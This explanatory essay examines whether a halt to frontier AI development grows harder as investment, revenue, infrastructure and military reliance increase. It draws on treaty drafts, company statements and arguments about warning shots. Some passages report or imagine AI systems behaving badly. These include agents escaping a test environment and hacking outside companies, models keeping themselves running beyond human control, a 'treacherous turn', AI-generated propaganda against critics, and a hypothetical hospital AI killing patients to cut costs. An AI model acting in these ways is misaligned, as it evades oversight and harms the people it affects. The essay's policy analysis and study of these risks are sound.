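# Why halting frontier AI becomes harder as economic and military dependence grows

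## What a halt to frontier AI means and where matters stand

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. In late 2026 a handful of companies lead that work, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some researchers, politicians and company employees think it may have to stop, because systems much more capable than today's could escape human control or help people carry out catastrophic attacks. A halt is a stop to building more capable frontier models, for a fixed time or with no end date. A pause is a halt meant to be temporary.

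People who agree that a halt may be necessary still disagree about when one could happen. Some argue that each advance brings more investment, revenue, military use and lobbying, so the longer everyone waits, the more a halt would mean giving up and the less likely it becomes. Others argue that governments will not accept a halt until AI's dangers and disruptions are obvious, which they expect to happen late. A third group argues that if people come to rely on AI because it serves them well, their reliance is a reason to continue.

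### Training, inference and compute thresholds

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions or more. Training is the computation that sets the weights, and at the frontier it takes thousands of specialized chips. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for users, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question or gives an AI agent a task. A government could impose a training-only halt, which would forbid anyone from training a more capable model but allow existing models to keep running.

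Regulators who want to limit training would usually measure the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is a limit on that total, above which the rules forbid a run or require permission for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

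That upper limit is stricter than a freeze at the present frontier. It would ban anyone from training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B again from scratch, though both were already out in 2025. Scher and colleagues use training figures of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B.

A fixed threshold also lets through more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get a better model out of the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research into training methods, which would be harder to enforce than the limits on chips. Outside monitored facilities, the draft would ban any concentration of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors can find and count chips, but they would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers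 to learn what researchers are working on.

### Who stops, what stops, and when

A single company can halt its own frontier AI development immediately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considered this option in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* and concluded that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, since it would mainly change who is in the lead. A pause by one country would achieve somewhat more. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the United States and China, without enforcement in other countries, might hold for a couple of years before the next competitor caught up.

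A wider agreement would last longer but is much harder to get. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause needs well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. They would have to agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that trained in secret while the rest waited could take the lead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) found that such checks still had no uniform standards and no independent body to carry them out.

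Halts also differ in what they stop. A halt on release keeps a model from the public but leaves it with its developer. Anthropic did this voluntarily in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which it at first shared with only about 40 organizations. A halt on release can limit misuse, but it does little about the danger that AI will speed up AI research, because the developer can still use the model to help develop its successor. A halt on use goes furthest, because it switches off systems that people already work with. The harm this does depends on dependence, meaning the loss that people, firms or armed forces would suffer if they had to replace AI with the best substitute. The word "halt" can also cover more than one of these. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Halt" to mean a worldwide moratorium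 on both developing and deploying frontier systems.

An early halt would begin at about today's capabilities, and a late one when AI matches people at most work or does most AI research itself. The time between the two is uncertain and may be short. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase, although the company reports that people remain much better at choosing which problems to work on. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimated a chance of about 60% that AI will be able to build its own successors by the end of 2028. The Fudan University analysis notes that Clark published no evidence for the figure. It also cites the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who objects that faster programming under human supervision is very different from a machine improving itself. If Clark is right, perhaps two years remain to begin an early halt.

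Some arguments about when to halt have nothing to do with dependence or public alarm. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, describes a "surgical pause" just before AI turns dangerous. The rationale is that research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) goes better with more advanced models to experiment on, so a pause is most useful late in development. But nobody may recognize the right moment. Scher and colleagues also warn that each year a halt is delayed, chips may spread further and AI may accelerate its own development, until inspectors can no longer verify a halt. A person can therefore want a late halt on scientific grounds and still believe that the politics will only get harder.

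### The Collingridge dilemma

The disagreement over timing is an example of an older problem, which *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) calls the "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its social effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are apparent, the technology is so embedded in economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1905, for example, a city could have restricted cars with little trouble, but had no way of knowing that they would lead to smog and suburban sprawl. By 1970 these effects were widely known, but millions of people lived where they could not manage without a car.

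The dilemma is that people lack the knowledge to control a technology when it is new and the power to control it later. Collingridge used case studies to try to identify why they lose that power. Entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale make a mature technology inflexible. One competitor cannot easily give up a product that its rivals also depend on, and converting a plant that took ten years to build takes more than a year.

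Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he looked for ways to keep some control over technologies even once they are in wide use. Since people must decide about new technologies without knowing what they will do, he argued, they should prefer decisions they can later reverse or correct. For AI, this would favor preparing the means of a halt before anyone is sure of needing it. Barnett and Scher propose something close to this, an "Off Switch" consisting of the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting on demand. They think even people who see no need for a halt today should want this machinery to exist.

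The two main camps in the AI debate each stress one half of Collingridge's dilemma. Advocates of an early halt stress the loss of power, and want to act before too many people and institutions have too much at stake. Those who expect a halt to come late, if at all, stress the lack of knowledge. In Collingridge's version nobody knows the harms early on, whereas in theirs some experts may feel quite sure of the danger, but voters and ministers have seen nothing yet that would justify what a halt would make them give up. Both camps can be right at once. The dilemma is a generalization from past technologies and gives no rate for either process, so it cannot settle whether knowledge of AI's harms will grow faster than the power to halt it shrinks.

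### What people have asked for

The oldest and best-known call for a halt is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published in March 2023. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and thousands of people signed it. Yet Astral Codex Ten reports that when a debate on pausing was held later that year, its organizers could not find one participant to defend a plain six-month pause. Many thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Others feared a "compute overhang," in which chips keep improving during a pause and AI leaps forward when it ends instead of advancing in steps.

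Later proposals for a halt ask for far more. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. MIRI's draft agreement, from November of that year, describes what such a prohibition could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops the advance of AI capabilities, potentially for decades, while today's AI stays in use. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement, acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

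The calls from companies in 2026 are more cautious. On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In its essay, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and that it expects it would do so itself if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The reception was cool, and the Fudan University analysts noted that the company had filed for a stock market listing three days before the essay appeared and released two new models five days after it.

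*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement released in July, has been signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior executives. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026). In Collingridge's terms, the employees and Anthropic asked for a decision that people can still correct later, and neither asked anyone to stop anything now.

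Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September and asked for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in July OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into outside companies. Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He still did not propose one, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

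In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei is blunter on this point and calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training or releases. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Meanwhile, Anthropic has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

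The replies show how far this falls short of a halt. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project welcomed the waiting period but estimated that it would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months, with wide uncertainty. Lifland's group would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China proved determined to race, they would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared Amodei's plan to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and insisted that the driver has to stop the car.

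Other companies have moved in Amodei's direction. On November 30, the day the second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. In *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) also count Google DeepMind among the companies that pleaded for strict limits that day. In a September letter, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI had already urged the laboratories to slow down together until safety work catches up (New York State Assembly, 2026).

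As of early December 2026, no law or treaty anywhere imposes a binding halt on frontier AI, so any laboratory with the chips to train a more capable model may do so. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, is voluntary. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, described in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), has not become law.

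## The case that growing dependence makes a later halt harder

Supporters of an early halt mostly agree that stopping today would be very hard, but they think stopping later would be harder still because companies and governments will become more reluctant to stop as AI improves. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) defines "human level" as the point when AI can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Once AI reaches that level, Dickens argues, it will be so valuable that the temptation to continue will be intense. A ban would also be harder to police, because one person in a garage with the latest model might do research that used to take a team of PhDs. Dickens also thinks it risky to rely on a plan that begins only after AI has changed society, perhaps beyond recognition.

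The AI researcher David Krueger argues similarly in *Stop AI Now* that with every day of delay, AI companies get richer and AI becomes more embedded in society and infrastructure. Both pieces are short and contain no measurements. Their claim combines several mechanisms, each of which could be strong or weak regardless of the others.

### Investment and sunk costs

Companies are building data centers for models that do not exist yet. Peter Barnett of MIRI, who co-wrote the "Off Switch" proposal, expects this to become a source of resistance to a halt. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that large investments assume AI will keep improving. A halt would remove the reason for making them. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) traces the boom to "great expectations" about the returns from AI. If a change in policy lowered those expectations, share prices would fall and households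 would spend less. Anyone with savings in the stock market therefore has a stake in continued AI progress.

An economist might object that money already spent on data centers is no reason to continue, because it is a sunk cost that no later decision can recover. Someone deciding whether to halt should compare only the future consequences of halting and continuing. If the next model is too dangerous to build, its developer's past spending doesn't change that.

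Investment can create resistance to a halt even among people who correctly ignore sunk costs. Suppose a company plans a data center that will cost $10 billion to build and will then earn $12 billion more than it costs to run. Before construction, a halt that made the data center useless would deprive the company of $2 billion in expected profit. After construction, the same halt would deprive it of $12 billion, because the $10 billion has been spent either way. The company now has six times as much money at stake in preventing the halt. Economists call what a finished investment earns above its running costs a quasi-rent, and each new data center gives companies more of it to defend.

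A milder halt that stopped only training would cost the company $5 billion after construction if it could still earn $7 billion by running existing models. But $7 billion does not cover what the building cost, and a company that borrowed the money might be unable to repay it. Its lenders would then have reason to oppose the halt too. Much of the investment in American AI rests on debt tied to unproven revenues, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026). Some obligations also lie in the future, so they are not sunk costs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing and puts the company's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion.

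Resistance to a halt comes from people who still have something to lose, including owners who expect profits, lenders awaiting repayment and workers whose jobs depend on further construction. The sunk-cost fallacy may add to it, since executives and ministers who approved the spending will not want to admit it was wasted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists sunk costs among the causes of technological lock-in, along with organizational routines and the advantages of using what everyone else uses.

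*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, argues that AI's long-lived and expensive physical assets create inertia. This applies more to buildings and power connections than to chips, which companies replace after some years. If investment slowed, much of the quasi-rent would run out on its own. The argument that a later halt is harder therefore depends on each round of investment being larger than the one before, as it has been so far.

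### Revenue

Revenue creates a different kind of stake because it grows as AI becomes more capable, even if nobody builds another data center. A company can charge a fraction of a programmer's salary for a model that helps the programmer, and could charge most of that salary for a model that does the whole job. For a model that does most jobs, the potential market would be the world's wages. Dickens therefore expects a halt to put much more money at stake once AI reaches human level than it would now.

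The prospect of that revenue already shapes company plans. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Many advocates of a halt want to stop before that step. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, a halt there would take away what the company has told investors it needs to survive. A company that depended only on selling its existing models would lose much less from such a halt.

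### Infrastructure and the military

A government that has the legal power and physical access to switch off an AI system may still find the consequences of doing so unacceptable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how this happens when finance, medicine or logistics runs on AI and no workable alternative remains. For example, a bank that has replaced its fraud investigators with an AI system can turn the system off at any time, but nobody left at the bank would know how to do the investigators' work.

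Dependence grows with capability because weak models assist people who could manage without them, while stronger models replace those people, whose skills leave with them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not treat this as inevitable. Organizations can make an interruption less disruptive by keeping independent fallback systems, retaining human experts and rehearsing the switch back. But they would have to pay for this preparation in years when the AI is working well, and a competitor that skipped it would have lower costs.

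These arguments count most directly against switching off AI that people already use. A halt on training alone would leave the bank's system running, and Barnett recommends allowing existing models to run for this reason.

Military reliance is harder to accommodate than commercial reliance, because an army needs a model at least as good as its opponent's, while a bank can keep using last year's. Even if armies could keep all their existing systems, generals would resist a halt on training unless they were sure that the other side had stopped too. This would be hard to verify, because the evidence would be in places that armies do not open to foreigners. Barnett warns that states may refuse to let inspectors count the chips in sensitive military data centers, and that a state expecting a global ban might stockpile chips. A war between the United States and China could make even talks about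 inspection impossible, and would put both sides under more pressure to build stronger AI.

### Company influence and distorted judgment

As AI companies grow richer, they can spend more on politics. Barnett expects them to lobby against a halt as they already lobby against regulation. Their leaders got where they are partly by believing in the benefits of advanced AI, and they stand to gain enormously from building it. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI similarly predicts that waiting will lead more people to invest in uses of AI that so far exist only in theory, which will mean more money for lobbying against a pause.

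Like oil and tobacco companies, AI companies can lobby to protect their products, but they can also use those products to write their arguments. Barnett worries that AI companies will use their models to sway public opinion, and cites a case where one apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. This influence would grow as models become more capable, even if political budgets stayed the same.

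Dickens also doubts that companies can assess the danger rationally, because they are under too much pressure to believe whatever lets them continue. A developer that pauses faces a certain loss, since its expected profits collapse and a rival may build the dangerous system anyway, whereas continuing risks a disaster that may not happen.

An AI company might keep building a model it considers dangerous even if it judges the risk without bias. For example, it might put the risk of catastrophe from its next model at 10%, and the risk from a rival's model at 9% if it drops out. Stopping would reduce the danger by one percentage point, and the company would lose its business. Bias makes this worse, because the evidence is ambiguous and a company under such pressure can persuade itself that the 10% risk is really 2%. As AI becomes more profitable, the certain loss from stopping grows, while the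 evidence of danger may stay just as open to dispute.

Publicly acknowledging the danger does not seem to remove the pressure to continue. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus, a document for raising money from investors, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe, since companies use that part of a prospectus to list every risk their lawyers can identify.

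The certain loss is smaller if everyone stops together, and Dickens says this argument applies more to one developer pausing alone. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes independently, shows why with an example of two countries racing to build superintelligence. He supposes that the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have reason to race. If the rival is going slowly, racing raises the risk that you die along with everyone else by 40 percentage points, so it can be in your own interest to go slowly too. A joint halt can therefore hold even if both countries act only in their own interest. The halt fails if one side thinks the risk is imaginary, and the pressures Dickens describes make that belief more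 likely.

### Barnett's map of the closing window

*The Closing Window*, which MIRI published in June 2026, makes the case most systematically. In it, Barnett asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they decided they had to. He starts from a regime like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, with a compute threshold, chips gathered in monitored data centers, international inspection, and limits on research. The paper identifies fifteen pathways, in four groups, by which governments could lose the ability to run such a regime, and rates how reversible each pathway is.

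| Group | Pathways and ratings |
|---|---|
| Hardware governance failures | Inability to track existing chips (difficult to reverse); inability to track new chip production (difficult); subversion of chip monitoring (reversible) |
| Erosion of training thresholds | Distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites (difficult); continued algorithmic progress (almost impossible); new paradigms, and models that gain ability by running for longer (almost impossible); failure of research restrictions (difficult) |
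| Catastrophically dangerous models | Development of such models; their release; release of models that can keep themselves running without people (all almost impossible) |
| Political feasibility | Societal dependence and public support (difficult); AI company influence (reversible); refusal of international verification (reversible); lack of deterrence and enforcement (reversible); geopolitical changes (difficult) |

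Barnett does not argue separately for the ratings of dependence and company influence, but the difference between them makes sense. A scandal or a new campaign finance law can quickly reduce a company's political power, but a society that has lost the skills to manage without AI needs years to retrain people.

The paper also marks which pathways cause or worsen others. Dependence and company influence worsen each other, which makes the "reversible" rating for company influence look less reassuring. A government may find it much harder to curb an AI company whose products its hospitals need than one whose products are a convenience. Company influence also makes states more likely to refuse inspections, and dependence worsens the problem of dangerous models being developed and released. In Barnett's scheme, however, dependence and company influence only worsen other pathways and do not directly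 cause any.

These links are the judgments of one researcher, Barnett, who does not estimate how strong they are or how fast they are growing. The scheme therefore shows how a halt could become harder, but not by how much.

### Costly or unenforceable

Barnett separates developments that make a halt more damaging from those that could make it impossible to enforce. Dependence belongs mainly to the first group. Governments could still halt AI in a society that relied on it heavily, if they were willing to accept the losses and the public anger. The trends that Barnett thinks could remove the option are all technical: the spread of chips to places nobody can track, advances in distributed training, the automation of AI research, and the creation of dangerous models that nobody can verifiably delete.

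A halt is harder to verify once a dangerous model exists. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on many machines, so the developer cannot prove to a rival state that every copy is gone, even if it is. Inspectors would then have to watch every small cluster that could run the model, instead of only a small number of large data centers.

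For anyone counting on a late halt, the difficulty of finding chips and model copies matters more than how much a dependent society would lose by halting. Public alarm might persuade a government to accept very large losses, but it would not help the government find the chips or copies. If Barnett is right about the technical trends, a late halt could fail even with overwhelming public support.

Enforcement problems can also turn a halt on training into a halt on use. Barnett suggests that if states stopped trusting the equipment that monitors chips, they might, as a last resort, power the chips down and let rival inspectors confirm that they were off. Everyone who relied on those chips to run existing models would lose the service, and the damage would depend on how much reliance had built up by then.

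Barnett admits that these pathways have no clear points of no return, and that governments may recognize one only after they have passed it. The paper therefore recommends taking early steps that cost relatively little, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to monitor what chips are doing. None of these steps would halt AI, but like the "Off Switch" they would keep a halt possible.

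### Why stopping takes time

Dickens's post builds on the researcher Katja Grace's short case for pausing AI as soon as possible. Grace doubts that anyone can stop AI at the precise moment they decide stopping is important, because stopping takes a while and AI keeps advancing meanwhile. Someone who wants to halt at a particular level of danger therefore has to begin the process well before AI reaches that level.

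Krueger says the US government would first have to decide to stop and open talks with China and perhaps a few other countries. Those countries would then have to agree on how to stop, and the rest of the world would have to join. PauseAI thinks the whole process, from protests to a treaty in force, could take many years. Dario Amodei opposes a pause but shares the worry about speed. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a day to say hello. AI models took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading companies.

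This delay would make a later halt harder even if governments became no slower. When AI speeds up its own development, it advances further during the same two years of negotiation. If Jack Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 is right, negotiators who needed two years for a treaty would have to begin now.

The US government could halt its own laboratories and work out the details afterwards. Krueger accepts that this would be quicker than a treaty, although the politics could still take arbitrarily long. But a halt by one country lasts only until others catch up. Governments could also shorten the delay by negotiating terms and testing inspection methods in advance, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". Grace's point is therefore a strong reason to start preparing now, but it supports an immediate halt only if the preparation is likely to take longer than the time remaining.

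Governments and companies might instead agree now to halt once AI reaches a specified level. That would give every company a reason to borrow, hire and train as fast as it can before the halt, just as Barnett expects states to stockpile chips. The parties would also have to agree that AI had reached that level, and those with the most to lose from a halt would have the most reason to deny it. A fixed date would avoid that dispute, and if leading companies publicly committed to the same one, each would know what the others expected, but the date might turn out to be too late.

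### Job losses

Dickens counters that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it starts to take people's jobs. The resulting political will could outweigh the economic incentive to continue. Barnett also accepts that job losses and misuse could offset public support for AI.

Jobs are the most awkward issue for the argument from dependence, because an AI that can do most jobs is immensely profitable and threatens most workers for the same reason. The profits would go to a fairly small group with money and access to politicians, but far more people would lose their jobs, and they would have votes. Dickens hopes that anger over job losses will be strong enough to make a pause much easier, but still wants to try for one as soon as possible. Dickens adds that AI may already be at human level by the time the political support and the rules for a pause exist.

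## The case that visible stakes make a later halt easier

As AI improves, job losses and other developments could make people more willing to halt it. At present few voters or ministers think AI is dangerous enough to justify a halt. In an interview quoted in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), Dario Amodei said that companies gave up profits in the world wars because they understood that there was an emergency, whereas the case for danger from AI was still "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in".

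People who expect a late halt think AI's own progress will create the emergency that prompts it. More capable models will make the warnings easier to believe, accidents will give people something to fear, and workers who lose their jobs will have little reason to defend the technology. Governments may then accept disruption that seemed unthinkable shortly before. In early 2020, many of them closed schools, borders and whole industries within weeks, once they could see hospitals filling with Covid patients.

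On this view, a late halt could cost far more than an early one and still be more likely, if belief in the danger grows faster than dependence. To take invented figures, suppose a finance minister expects a halt to cost $100 billion and sees a 1-in-10,000 chance that AI will cause a disaster costing $100 trillion. The expected loss from continuing is $10 billion, so the minister refuses to halt. Five years later, dependence has raised the cost of a halt to $1 trillion, but a run of accidents has persuaded the minister that the chance of disaster is 1 in 20. The expected loss from continuing is now $5 trillion, so the minister favors a halt.

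Some evidence suggests that demands for restraint rise with AI capability. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI) observed that before 2022 hardly any of the people worried about AI risk were demanding immediate strict regulation, and that such demands were commonplace a year or so later. The main changes over that period were better AI and more public attention. He expected attention to keep growing roughly in proportion to how impressive the systems became, until it exceeded the attention given to climate change or inflation. The essay put the chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at between 10% and 50%. Barnett thinks such a pause would probably do more harm than good, so his forecast was not wishful thinking. However, his evidence was anecdotal and came mostly from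 people who were already worried.

Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026 fits this pattern, but he still rejects a halt. More than three years of growing demands have not produced a binding halt anywhere.

### Why some supporters of a halt would wait

Some people would choose a late halt even if an early one were politically possible. Dickens, who disagrees with them, gives their two main reasons: AI will not be catastrophically dangerous until it reaches human level, and human-level AI will help with safety research. If they are right, a halt today would use up time that researchers could spend better later.

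Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops the second reason. Safety researchers have to guess how a dangerous system will behave until it exists. Then they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, and would then slow because researchers would have tried the most promising ideas. For many of the risk levels Bostrom considers, the best plan is to develop AI quickly until it can match people generally, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

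Bostrom keeps the pause short because people die while they wait for the medical advances that superintelligence might bring. In the simplest version of the model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it works and cures aging. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, life expectancy with it is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 for any x below about 97%. This calculation counts only people alive today, and anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer wait to reduce the risk of extinction. The lengths of the fast and slow periods are also assumptions, since nobody has had such a system to study.

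Dickens doubts that the windfall would go mainly to safety. An AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, and it will probably be better at speeding up capability research, because progress there is easier to measure and AI tends to do best at tasks with measurable results. The windfall therefore depends on a halt that stops capability research while safety research continues with the same models.

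There is also a political reason to wait. The researcher Carl Shulman argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the momentum for strong measures would be much greater once there was clear evidence of AI's capabilities. An early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up political will that would achieve more later. Bostrom adds that if an early pause comes to seem pointless, people may refuse the next one. With little support today, campaigners might get only what *We're not ready* calls a "partial pause", which binds some countries but not others.

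However, a first pause may not use up people's willingness to pause again. It would leave behind inspectors, rules and proof that governments can stop AI, all of which would make a second pause easier. Much would depend on whether people thought the first had accomplished anything.

### Accidents as warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that shows people a larger danger. Cappelen and colleagues discuss warning shots in a survey of how humanity might survive advanced AI. One possibility is a "cultural plateau", in which people ban research that would make AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. Such a ban is hard to achieve because most people do not believe in the danger, the benefits tempt developers and governments, and each competitor expects the others to continue if it stops.

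The philosophers see three ways to a ban. People might reach one through reflection and debate, as they did in ending chattel slavery, or future AI systems might persuade them. The third way is through accidents, which could help with two of the obstacles. A bad enough accident could convince people of the danger. It could also create a Schelling point, an option that parties settle on because each expects the others to choose it. For example, if a particular capability had just caused a disaster, rival states might find it natural to agree to ban that capability.

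Only some accidents could lead to a ban. Small accidents are likely but persuade few people. Large ones would persuade almost everyone but are less likely, and the largest would leave no one alive to pass a ban. AI must also clearly be the cause, and the fault must be one that engineers cannot easily fix. Otherwise people will blame an operator's mistake or accept a patch. Cappelen and colleagues think a narrowly avoided disaster might be enough, and note that supporters of a ban could even fake one.

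In a thought experiment called the Crucial Scenario, a successful safeguard leads to a worse disaster. In 2030 an AI system is about to destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody restrains further development. By 2040 a more powerful system can get around the old safeguard, and it destroys humanity. If the safeguard had failed in 2030, the loss of the city might have led to a ban that saved everyone else.

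Preventing accidents may therefore make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that anyone should let a particular accident happen, since it would harm real people and might barely change the chance of a ban. They propose adding "accident leveraging" to safety work, which means preparing to use an accident or near-accident to secure a ban. Campaigners would hold the whole industry responsible instead of a few bad companies. They might also favor laws that make developers pay for harm afterwards over licensing systems that try to prevent it, because licensing leaves fewer accidents to learn from.

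The proposal assumes that a suitable accident will come before AI is beyond control, that people will draw the right lesson from it, and that the ban will last. Cappelen and colleagues themselves give examples for and against this. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island injured nobody but made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States. But air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and car crashes more than 1 million, and governments have banned neither cars nor most of the machines that pollute. People depended far more on cars than on airships, so these examples suggest that an AI accident would be more likely to lead to a ban if it happened before AI was so widely used.

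*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists eight conditions for a warning shot to work. The event has to happen, and happen early enough for governments to respond. It has to be vivid, sudden and surprising. People have to attribute it to AI and direct their anger at further AI development, and a workable policy has to be ready.

An engineered pandemic would be highly visible, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped cause it, and governments would probably use more AI to fight it. COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. The strict measures of 2020 show that governments will make large sacrifices during an emergency, but they may not keep making them to prevent another one.

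A cyberattack on a power or fuel network would be easier to trace to AI. In 2021, before capable AI agents existed, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline, which caused shortages and panic buying. But after a similar attack carried out with AI, many people would conclude that they needed better AI for defense. A startling success with AI weapons would make armies want more of them. Either event could speed up AI development.

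People might not even realize that a disaster was a single event. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* imagines an AI that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimize costs and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time, and each hospital might blame something different. Unless campaigners had taught the public beforehand what such an event would mean, the usual result would be confusion, misplaced blame or acceptance. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise concludes that warning shots may come but that people have to prepare now to use them. Both argue against simply waiting for an accident, but they leave open the possibility that a well-prepared campaign could succeed after one.

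### The Oslo reply

In *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred of the University of Oslo agree that visible harm may be necessary for a ban, but think accidents are the wrong kind. Their first objection is ethical. They doubt that it is permissible to follow a strategy that makes serious accidents significantly more likely in order to win support for a ban that may never come and may not be needed.

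Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they had never proposed causing accidents, only working hard to get a ban when one happens. They also denied that leveraging amounts to allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense, even if it makes them more likely. This defense works well for a campaigner who drafts a bill in advance, but less well for someone who opposes licensing because it would prevent too many accidents.

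The Oslo pair's practical objection is that a useful accident has to be alarming enough to unite people but small enough to recover from. Companies would describe a minor accident as a glitch they could fix. After a near-extinction, it might be too late to regain control. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was powerful enough to take control. Nick Bostrom has called this a "treacherous turn".

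Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger over automation instead. If AI replaces workers quickly, many will be unemployed while they look for new jobs or retrain. Some may give up on retraining, expecting AI to take the next job before they are ready. Companies cannot dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch, and it affects many people who would never join a campaign about extinction. Labor unions could lead the movement, with support from small business owners and even employers' organizations whose members fear going out of business. Unions in different countries could then press their governments to sign and enforce a global ban. The workers would be trying to protect their jobs, but a freeze on AI would also reduce the risk of extinction.

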